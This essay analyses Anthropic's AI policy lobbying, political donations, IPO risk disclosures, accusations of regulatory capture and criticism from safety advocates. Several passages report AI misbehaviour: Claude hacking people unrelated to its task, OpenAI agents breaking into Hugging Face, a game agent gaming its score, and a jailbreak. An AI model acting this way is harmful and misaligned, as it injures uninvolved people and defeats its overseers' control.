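Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the company's first gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. That law may have left the company no choice about the restriction. Most people had wrongly assumed in February that the company was paying for election advertisements, and before the disclosure neither Anthropic nor the group had corrected a string of prominent articles that made the same mistake. The mistake helped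 them both, because politicians who favoured AI safeguards could believe that a rich ally would defend them.

The restriction also matters less than it seems to. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that may take part in elections as long as this is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Suppose it raises $10 million from other donors. Without Anthropic's gift, it could spend just under $5 million of that on elections. Anthropic's $20 million for public education raises its budget to $30 million, so it could spend the full $10 million from other donors on elections. The gift would then about double what the group could spend on elections, even though none of it paid for advertisements about candidates.

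It is not always easy to tell which advertisements count as political activity under the tax rules. Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to phone him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. According to Transformer, the advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it did not necessarily count.

### The Bores race and other candidates

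The biggest contest between the two sides was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that supported him, part of what Earle calls a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. One primary is poor evidence of the money's effect, since Manhattan voters had many other reasons to prefer one candidate over the other.

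A year after Anthropic publicly criticised Bores's RAISE Act, Public First Action, a group that Anthropic funds, was spending millions to elect him to Congress, where he could write federal bills. He is an odd candidate for a company that wants only lenient laws, so the spending counts in Anthropic's favour. It counts only a little, because Public First Action, not Anthropic, chose him, and Anthropic's own money probably did not reach him directly. The company's first gift excluded federal elections, and its second arrived after New York's June primary.

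Public First Action spent less to support other candidates. It spent about $100,000 on an advertisement praising Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had written in a candidate survey that "government oversight is essential" to deal with the harms of AI. It also works with three super PACs, one of them for Republicans. Together, the three had spent $3.48 million by April.

Anthropic also has a more conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which it formed in April to give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year. The company's registered lobbyists include a former chief of staff to a Republican congresswoman and a former Senate liaison for President Biden, and Amodei has pointed to an advisory council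 with senior officials from Trump's first administration. A company would want connections to both parties whether it was seeking strict laws, weak ones or government contracts.

Anthropic's donations are a decent argument against the view that it simply wants to be left alone. Leading the Future was already raising money for lighter regulation, which would have reduced Anthropic's obligations along with everyone else's. If Anthropic had cared only about reducing its obligations, it could have given nothing and let its competitors' backers pay.

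It does not address the criticism that Anthropic wants rules that hurt other companies. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle. According to AllMind's summary, Public First Action's agenda included transparency about models, export controls on chips, and targeted rules on biological and cyber risks. Transparency places little burden on Anthropic, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic was funding a programme it already wanted, with a sum equal to about five hours of its third-quarter revenue.

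### What Anthropic told investors

Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic had to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus became public in late October. It has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the disclosures cover topics including human extinction, the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

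Lawyers write the risk sections of a prospectus defensively, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out, while a warning about something that never happens does the company almost no harm. The warnings are also about losses to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote so much about those losses and so little about the dangers to everybody else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. That is a reasonable complaint about what the law requires, but it would be strange to expect a document for people buying shares to cover the dangers to the public.

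In passages that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic warned investors that it had argued for rules and industry standards that could raise its compliance costs, restrict its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". Taken literally, this is the opposite of raising rivals' costs, but a company that secretly expected its proposals to hurt its rivals might have included the same warning, because the proposals could still go wrong. The risk section also wouldn't be expected to describe a law's advantages, since its purpose is to list what might do harm.

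The phrase "relative to competitors" is also puzzling if the rules apply to every frontier developer. It makes more sense for standards that Anthropic adopts and others ignore, or for competitors abroad whom an American law would not reach. When the company discussed rules on using AI to speed up AI development elsewhere, it said only that the measures "would apply to us" and could slow its growth, without comparing itself to competitors.

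Anthropic told investors that regulators "have and could continue to" use its disclosures as grounds for treating it more strictly than less open competitors. The claim about the past is better evidence than the warning about the future, because Anthropic could check it before filing. If it is right, a law requiring every developer to publish the same information would remove a disadvantage that Anthropic has now. That gives the company a business reason to support laws like SB 53, and it is the closest these passages come to showing a commercial benefit from regulation. This reason is fairly innocent, since officials should not treat a company worse for being open.

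Anthropic also warned that its positions on AI policy could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", a warning that Stanciuc (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company had good reason to fear this. President Trump had already called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", and the June withdrawal had shown how much damage a hostile administration could do. It is harder to say how much of the risk came from asking for safety laws, because Anthropic was also dealing with the administration over military use of its models.

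The prospectus broadly matches what Amodei had said publicly about pacing. Anthropic told investors it wanted industry-wide standards so that AI would not advance faster than the safety and security practices it needs. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other measures only if the whole industry did. He also describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

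So Anthropic was telling investors that it needs self-improving AI to compete, while telling the public that the law should slow this technology down. These positions are compatible if the law binds every developer, because Anthropic would then have much less reason to fear falling behind. They would conflict if Anthropic asked for a limit that exempted its own research. In November, it postponed a training run without waiting for its competitors, which went a little further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus would suggest.

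The larger difference is between the prospectus and the draft bill, which Politico had published ten days before Lansing read the filing. In the passages Lansing reproduces, Anthropic says its advocacy could add to its costs but does not mention the draft's federal preemption, which would have reduced those costs. A company need not warn investors about a law that would save it money, so the prospectus's warnings are a poor guide to how much of Anthropic's lobbying is at its own expense.

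## Why do opponents of AI regulation accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture?

People who oppose AI regulation expect new rules to cost smaller companies far more than Anthropic, so Anthropic's warnings that the rules would cost it money do not reassure them. After Amodei called for "responsible and thoughtful regulation" on the television programme 60 Minutes, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other "highly capitalized incumbents", which can afford to comply when newcomers cannot.

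The argument works even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. If the company's warnings persuaded Congress to require months of testing, an outside evaluator and government approval before any developer releases a model, Anthropic could go on selling its older models while it waited, and it already employs people who do much of this work. A start-up with one model and six months' cash might go bankrupt first. An open-weight developer could be even worse off. If the law required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model, Anthropic could comply, but a company that lets people download its models could not. The few executives whose companies survived would then control a technology they had called too dangerous for most people to build, and their companies could charge more for it.

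### The October 2025 dispute

The best-known version of the charge was a response to a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text he published on 13 October, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI models had begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors, and partly because developers still could not reliably make a system pursue the goals they intended. As an example of the second problem, he recalled an AI from 2016 that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

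Clark's policy requests were much milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and he wanted the public to force them to release data about jobs, mental health, child safety and misbehaving AI systems. He did not ask for licences or for limits on who may build AI.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

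The argument soon became more partisan. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts that Sacks attacked Hoffman's politics and said the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. A chatbot's political leaning has nothing to do with whether a safety law shuts out start-ups, and adding this complaint made Sacks's original one harder to assess.

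Amodei published a reply on 21 October. He spent much of it on where he agreed with President Trump and on Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement. On start-ups, he wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from publishing safety protocols, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that damaging start-ups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

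The point about customers proves less than he suggests. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude pays Anthropic, but one that trains a competing model takes business from it. Anthropic could rationally want thousands of start-ups building on Claude and no new competitors. The exemption is the better argument because it also covers start-ups that compete directly with Claude.

Sacks gave no evidence for his claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the states' activity. By then Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 but had publicly criticised New York's RAISE Act, the other leading frontier safety bill of that year. Many state AI laws dealt with subjects other than frontier safety, and some of these can burden small companies that merely use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending.

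A Washington Examiner opinion article argues that Amodei's financial stake in AI justifies some scepticism about his motives. His accusers' financial interests justify the same scepticism. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Elon Musk, who replied "Indeed" to Sacks's attack on Hoffman, owned xAI, which competed directly with Anthropic and was one of the five companies that SB 53 covered when it passed. But Musk had supported the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so he has not consistently opposed regulation.

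404 Media thought many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that Clark's warnings were self-serving, but found the argument less compelling coming from Sacks and Musk, who had gained influence by working directly for the president. Hoffman was not neutral either, because his venture capital firm, Greylock, was an investor in Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

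### The August 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Amodei that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision, in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI.

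Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. Baker then thanked another X user for "setting the record straight", but said that serious people in Silicon Valley believed some version of the story because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging. Baker's second-hand quotation and his later observation that other people found it believable are very little evidence of what Amodei wants.

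Sacks also argued, independently of the rumour, that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He said models would wait for approval while Chinese developers, free of such rules, moved ahead. Sacks thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, and he believes Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute widely.

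In a long post on X on 15 August, Amodei called this a false choice. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He thought AI would tend to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. He argued that open-weight models help only somewhat, since whoever owns the most chips can still do the most with those models. He also said the tests Anthropic was recommending to the government were stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which would help companies trying to catch up.

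Baker had also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so feeding opposition to data centres. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his reply that ordinary people already distrusted companies and governments, and that the industry would win them over by "actually curing cancer", not by advertising. Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because Anthropic needs data centres as much as any of its competitors. If its warnings make them harder to build, then fear-mongering to get a favourable law would also hurt Anthropic.

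Kahn agreed with Amodei on regulation. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, although he accepted that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is not very reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. In an industry with five leading companies, a badly designed rule could drive out two of them, and new competitors might never replace them.

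Kahn is more persuasive about China, which already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. China's launch rules are a stronger example. Since 2023, many public chatbots there have had to go through a government security assessment and registration before launch, yet Chinese developers have made rapid progress. An American approval process could still do harm, but Sacks was wrong to treat delay as a burden only American companies would bear.

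### The case for open models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge in defense of open models in November 2025. Anthropic had just reported that Chinese state-backed hackers were using Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they were spreading fear with dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

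LeCun's employer, Meta, had released some of the best-known open-weight models and so had a stake in the question, but LeCun had defended open research for years. His suspicion about the studies looks weaker now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform that Thomas Wolf co-founded. The break-in showed that companies had not invented the danger of AI hacking to frighten senators. But OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so the incident is not an argument for leaving AI to companies like it.

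Hugging Face was among the signatories of that month's letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. One of the letter's arguments was that reliance on a few closed models is fragile. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June had strengthened this argument, since a business that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running it throughout. Kahn mentions a Financial Times report that the British government was studying, partly because of the June order, how losing access to American frontier models would affect its economy.

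According to Axios, Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter left it alone in defending a closed business model that Google and OpenAI also still depended on. Capital Brief reported that Amazon's cloud division signed, even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. If Anthropic had wanted to shut out open models without attracting attention, it could have signed the letter and lobbied against them in private. Its refusal shows that it disagreed with part of the letter and accepted some bad publicity as a result, but not that it wanted open models banned.

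### Who has paid under the rules Anthropic backed

The laws that Anthropic has endorsed do not prohibit open-weight models. SB 53 requires Meta to publish a safety framework but still allows it to release a model's weights. The law also does not impose its full duties on small companies. Amodei overstated this exemption in his August post when he wrote that the law completely exempts every company below the revenue threshold. Smaller developers of very large models still have lighter duties under it.

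Hardly any start-up will soon use enough computing to be subject to even those duties. With the chips from the earlier training example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour, and a company that can spend that much on computing for one model can afford to report an accident.

Sacks did not name a start-up that SB 53 had hurt, and in October 2025 he could not have, because the law did not take effect until the following January. It has now been in force for 11 months, with no documented case of a start-up closing or giving up a model because of it. Some harm would be hard to see, such as an investor deciding not to fund a new developer. But people who say the law is crushing the industry should by now be able to name at least one company it has badly hurt.

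Sacks's theory is also hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Anthropic's largest competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, Google's and Meta's trade groups fought SB 53, and Google and OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts proposal that The Information reported. If these bills protected rich companies from start-ups, all three would have benefited and should have welcomed them. Perhaps they expected the rules to cost them more than the protection was worth, or more than they would cost Anthropic. In the second case, Anthropic would be gaining an edge over other large companies, which is a different complaint from the one about start-ups.

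This evidence for Anthropic is getting weaker, because the large companies increasingly agree. OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law in 2026. In his June essay, Amodei was pleased to see Anthropic's "peers come around to the same positions". The software developer Simon Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing AI development. They included Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many of them probably signed because they were worried, and the summer's accidents gave them reason to be. But a start-up has more reason to scrutinize a rule when all its biggest competitors support it.

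### From disclosure to licensing

A more careful opponent could accept that SB 53 doesn't harm start-ups but still object that it is a step toward licensing. They could argue that once companies have to file safety documents, an official has to read them, and that after the next accident someone will propose letting that official reject them.

A passage in Clark's 2025 speech supports this reading. He said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that one would surely come. He wanted a transparency regime and policy ideas to be ready beforehand. Clark meant that the public should have a say in those ideas, and preparing for a disaster one expects is sensible. Still, Anthropic's requests roughly followed the course he described, and opponents who predicted in 2025 that it would not stop at transparency were right. It asked for disclosure in 2025. In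 June 2026 it asked for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, and in November it asked for speed limits.

Opponents still have to show that the later rules would shut competitors out. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson argues in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the officials who enforce it, as U.S. airlines did with the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency in Stigler's example. This danger remains even if the company had no part in writing the law and the legislators meant well.

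But the Board controlled routes and fares. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulated aircraft safety, and new airlines soon appeared after Congress freed the market in 1978, even though the FAA's rules stayed in place. Amodei wants to imitate the FAA, so the example counts against licensing companies based on whether the market needs them, but much less against testing their products. Safety regulators can fail too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In that case, Boeing's influence made the rules too lenient rather than keeping a competitor out.

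Sacks's point about queues is the best argument against an approval system, because a wait of the same length could leave a challenger out of money but not Anthropic. A challenger that spends $1 billion a year and has nothing on sale yet would spend about $164 million while waiting two months for permission to release its first model. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, would take in roughly $11 billion over the same two months from models it already sells.

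Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would spare most start-ups from this, but not all. A training run at its computing threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the same chip price, and that figure will fall as chips improve. A start-up's main protection is the additional test of revenue or research spending. If a later Congress dropped that test and kept the computing threshold, the law would cover many more companies. The challenger in the example is at the $1 billion spending line and would have full duties as soon as it crossed it. Strict deadlines for the regulator, and lighter tests for models no more capable than those already on the market, would remove much of the unfairness.

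Under Anthropic's preferred form of pacing, which Amodei says he wants, the government would slow the very best models and leave those behind them free to catch up. He thinks this would hurt the leading companies' business, and it would probably narrow Anthropic's lead. But once a challenger caught up, the limit would apply to it as well. This would give Anthropic, which is currently ahead, some protection, because the challenger could not overtake it by moving faster.

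The draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices is the strongest evidence against a hidden plan for licensing. It required no licenses and made the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model. If Anthropic had secretly wanted a powerful gatekeeper, its private text should have been stricter than its public one. Anthropic may have had selfish reasons for writing the bill this way, but a company hoping to use the government to keep competitors off the market would hardly have given the government so little power to do so.

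### Are the accusations "basically nonsensical"?

Amodei knew that asking for regulation would bring this charge. In his September 2026 essay on pacing, he wrote that Anthropic had supported well-considered rules even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In his December post, he said more bluntly that critics apply the idea of capture to AI "in basically nonsensical ways".

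That is a fair answer to the claim that SB 53 was a plot against start-ups. The claim almost reverses who was likely to gain from the bill and who was likely to lose.

Amodei's reply about exemptions for small companies is much too dismissive as a general answer. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would obtain weak rules, and the reply does not address that fear. It also does not fully answer Erickson, because an exemption in the original law cannot guarantee that officials will treat a large new competitor fairly ten years later.

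Amodei's own suggestions also give critics reasonable cause for concern. In August he supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees, and it writes and enforces their rules under government supervision. An AI version could draw on expertise that civil servants lack. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could end up paying most of the budget of the body that tests new competitors' models, which could give them influence over it unless the law gave outsiders control of its board and standards.

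## Why do other critics say that Anthropic asks for too little regulation?

David Sacks thinks Anthropic's influence leads to too many rules. Safety advocates, by contrast, complain that the rules Anthropic supports are too weak for the dangers its own leaders describe. Critics of corporate power would prefer that the company not write rules at all.

### Warnings and requests

Safety advocates start from what Amodei himself says about the technology. He began his June 2026 policy essay by comparing lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to Axios, he also warned that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow the hacking abilities of Mythos. If lawmakers are that slow and the risks may come that soon, a law that Congress passes this year may have to deal with the models of 2028 or 2029. Somebody who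 believed this would want a law that was strict enough for those models or that a regulator could tighten later. The draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices was neither. Hashim feared it would also end a rare period in which Congress was willing to act, and so delay anything stronger.

The complaint predates the draft. In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz was glad that Amodei had stated the risks but disappointed that he had not called for stronger action. Mowshowitz took its message to be that AI might kill everyone, but that people should be careful not to ask for anything too burdensome. At the time, Amodei still recommended starting with transparency laws.

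Amodei has since asked for much more. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* suggests that Anthropic's employees ask why the company is "consistently against the kinds of regulation that would slow everyone down". "Consistently" has been inaccurate since September 2026, when Amodei proposed pacing, but Anthropic left pacing out of its draft bill. In the statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said some of these ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. That is a fair excuse for leaving out pacing, which was about a month old, but not for leaving out the licensing of evaluators, which Anthropic had listed as a subject for federal law in June.

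Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes the harshest version of the charge. Her *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed") says that Anthropic lobbies against AI regulation. In her view, the company gets credit for mildly favourable public remarks, while most of its private lobbying is the same as that of other AI companies. The only bill she names is SB 1047. She says Anthropic's lobbyists appeared to say something different about it in private, but she does not report what they said. She also says she was told that Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it would be "anti-competitive", which she clearly regards as an excuse. The concern had more basis than she allows, since subscribers sued four AI companies in September after their leaders had only praised a slowdown in public.

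The leaked draft supports Elmore's suspicion that Anthropic asks for less in private. Her claim that it lobbies like everyone else is harder to defend, because Anthropic publicly fought a liability shield that OpenAI wanted in Illinois. Her claim that the company never formally supported SB 1047 is nearly right. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about that bill. By December he was describing its position as cautious support.

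### Should an AI company write AI law?

Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labour, objects to Anthropic writing the draft as well as to its contents. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) rejects all the AI companies' plans for serving the public and calls Anthropic's draft a bad joke, and "a remarkably self-serving one". He thinks it would have required very little of the company while "sapping the political will for more meaningful efforts".

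Merchant's best evidence is the accidents of summer 2026. In one, Anthropic's software sent false tips about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. In another, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Merchant points out that none of these accidents would have let the government block a model under the draft bill, although some of the acts were felonies. He quotes a popular joke by Annia Ciezadlo, who wrote on X that under the bill "Anthropic can kill 49 people and steal up to a billion dollars" before anyone could legally stop it.

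The joke exaggerates, and so does Merchant. He writes that the draft would have permitted this much harm "without penalty" and presumably protected Anthropic from liability. But the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion applied only to the power to block a model, and people injured by a model could still have sued under state common law. He also says the draft would have changed "precisely nothing" about how Anthropic does business, but it included clauses on outside evaluators, security and containment failures.

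These mistakes do not affect his argument about authorship, which would apply to a strict bill too. A company that writes the first draft chooses which subjects the bill covers and what counts as a moderate position, and busy staff may then correct its clauses instead of asking what is missing. The victims of a fraud scheme have no lobbyists to send Congress a competing draft.

But lawmakers would write worse rules if they never heard from the people who build the models. It would be odd to design an incident-reporting system without asking a developer how it detects incidents. It is easier to object to Anthropic keeping its draft secret than to its having views. If Anthropic published every bill text the day it gave it to a legislator, lawmakers would get the same expertise, and critics could point out the missing licences before staff copied the clauses. This would not satisfy Merchant,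 who also objects to the money and access that get a company's proposals read.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily, and called "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy. But public criticism probably could not have served as a check on a confidential draft.

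Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticized Anthropic's internal safety policy for focusing on the wrong harms. The institute's page lists some present harms, including the use of Claude in fraud schemes, attempts to create malware, and the theft of Mexican government data. Her criticism also fits the draft bill, which left fraud off its list of dangers that could justify blocking a model.

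It fits the rest of Anthropic's lobbying less well. In Illinois, the company supported a bill that would have made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child. In June 2026, alongside its proposals on catastrophic risk, it published an economic plan that included wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios. Hacking is also both a present harm and a catastrophic risk, since a model that steals a government's data today may be able to shut down a power grid later. Still, Khlaaf and the safety advocates want different things. For example, lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would please Hashim but do little to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

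### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was not satisfied with Cimino's defence of the draft. On 19 October 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he found hard to reconcile with its reputation. Amodei answered two days later with a long post on X.

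The first four items on Calvin's list concern the AI race itself: Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made $500 billion of deals for computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and now has Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call for pacing.

The other five have more to do with policy. Amodei defended two of them, the dropped promise to pause and the weaker compliance framework, as necessary for flexibility. The remaining three were a letter to Congress, a remark after White House accords on AI that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei took responsibility for these three and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better, but suggested that a company should not expect to avoid all mistakes.

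In its letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people who had nothing to do with its task, Anthropic said that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A misconfiguration is an error in how people set up a test, and better procedures can fix it. Misaligned goals would mean that the model had pursued something its developers did not want, which is a much stronger reason for Congress to regulate. Anthropic later walked the letter back. But legislators rely on developers for facts they cannot check, and a reassuring account of an incident can lead them to weaken a bill even if no one asks for an amendment.

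Amodei answered mainly with his own list of nine things Anthropic had done in the same year that he said were good for safety and very costly commercially. Three were about policy: its work on SB 53 and other state laws, his June essay, and its support for export controls on chips. The other six were strict safeguards against biological misuse, the delayed release of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, detailed safety reports, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list.

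Some of the costs are easy to believe. Constantin reports him as saying that biologists joke about how strict Claude's safeguards are, and that competitors use this to win customers. At the $1.5 trillion that investors thought Anthropic was worth in November, the fund's 5% would be worth $75 billion, nearly 1,900 times what the company gave to Public First Action. That is good evidence that its owners will give up money, but giving away shares does not change what its lobbyists ask for.

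The delay of Mythos is a mixed case. Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them to the general public until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners working on cyber defence could use them. He thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic may therefore have used about half of an eight-month lead in that skill to give defenders a head start.

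The White House had also asked Anthropic not to widen access, so the delay may not have been entirely the company's choice. Mowshowitz believes that legitimate outside considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the nine cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt writes that the government forced the new models offline within days of their release because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told officials about the jailbreak.

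Amodei concedes that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each item. His argument is stronger for the list as a whole, because nine separate selfish explanations would be hard to believe. But a single explanation covers most of the items. A company that markets itself as responsible benefits from strict safeguards, safety reports and a public benefit fund because they make it look responsible. This explanation is weakest for the actions that made powerful enemies, such as refusing the Pentagon.

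In his reply, Amodei also explains why Anthropic will make only limited sacrifices. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for other companies by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. On that theory, falling behind is itself bad for safety, so Anthropic has a reason to avoid any sacrifice that would make it fall behind. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it is no reason to ask for a weak law, because a strict law that bound every frontier developer would not change Anthropic's position relative to the others. If anything, a sincere believer in the race to the top should want Congress to make every competitor match Anthropic's best practices, and Amodei does not explain why the draft asked for less.

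Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues that people must judge Anthropic by its actions. This sounds like Amodei's own argument, but it leads to a different conclusion if the relevant actions are lobbying. Those actions include giving Congress a bill and testifying for mandatory audits in Illinois, and the testimony counts in Anthropic's favour. An essay on pacing counts for less until the company supports a bill that includes pacing. A delayed product launch is evidence about how Anthropic treats its customers' safety, not about which laws it wants.

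### The clash with the Pentagon

The dispute with the Defense Department is the biggest risk on Amodei's list. In early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude make decisions to kill without human oversight or let the government use it for mass surveillance of Americans. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

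Anthropic risked a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of its annual revenue of $33.2 billion. The label threatened much more, because defence contractors that use a blacklisted supplier may lose government work. The administration also became hostile to Anthropic just as the company was asking Washington for safety laws. Anthropic tried to repair relations in early March with a statement so conciliatory that Techdirt compared it to a hostage note "written in business casual".

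A company that cared only about revenue would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer over how that customer would use Claude, which is strong evidence that its principles are not only advertising. But in the same month it dropped its promise to pause, unwilling to risk its position in the AI race by stopping alone. Its requests to Congress could resemble either decision, so lawmakers cannot predict them from the Pentagon dispute.

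Refusing a customer is also different from asking for a law. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* sets out the questions behind the dispute, such as whether language models should control lethal autonomous weapons, how the government may use AI to process intelligence, and who decides what "any lawful use" permits. It says Congress should settle many of these questions, though legislators cannot foresee every choice officials will make when deploying a system. Anthropic settled two of them by contract, but only for its own model, so the department could still buy from a competitor willing to allow the uses Anthropic refused.

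Elmore sees the refusal as a bid for power and a sign that a larger Anthropic could refuse to follow an elected government. This seems unfair, since any supplier may decline to sell something, and Anthropic suffered for doing so. Her worry would become more serious if the government could no longer do without Claude. Anthropic could address it by asking Congress to forbid the same uses for every AI company, so that elected officials rather than its executives made the rule. Anthropic's lobbying reports mention military AI and the department's acceptable-use rules, but not what the company asked for.

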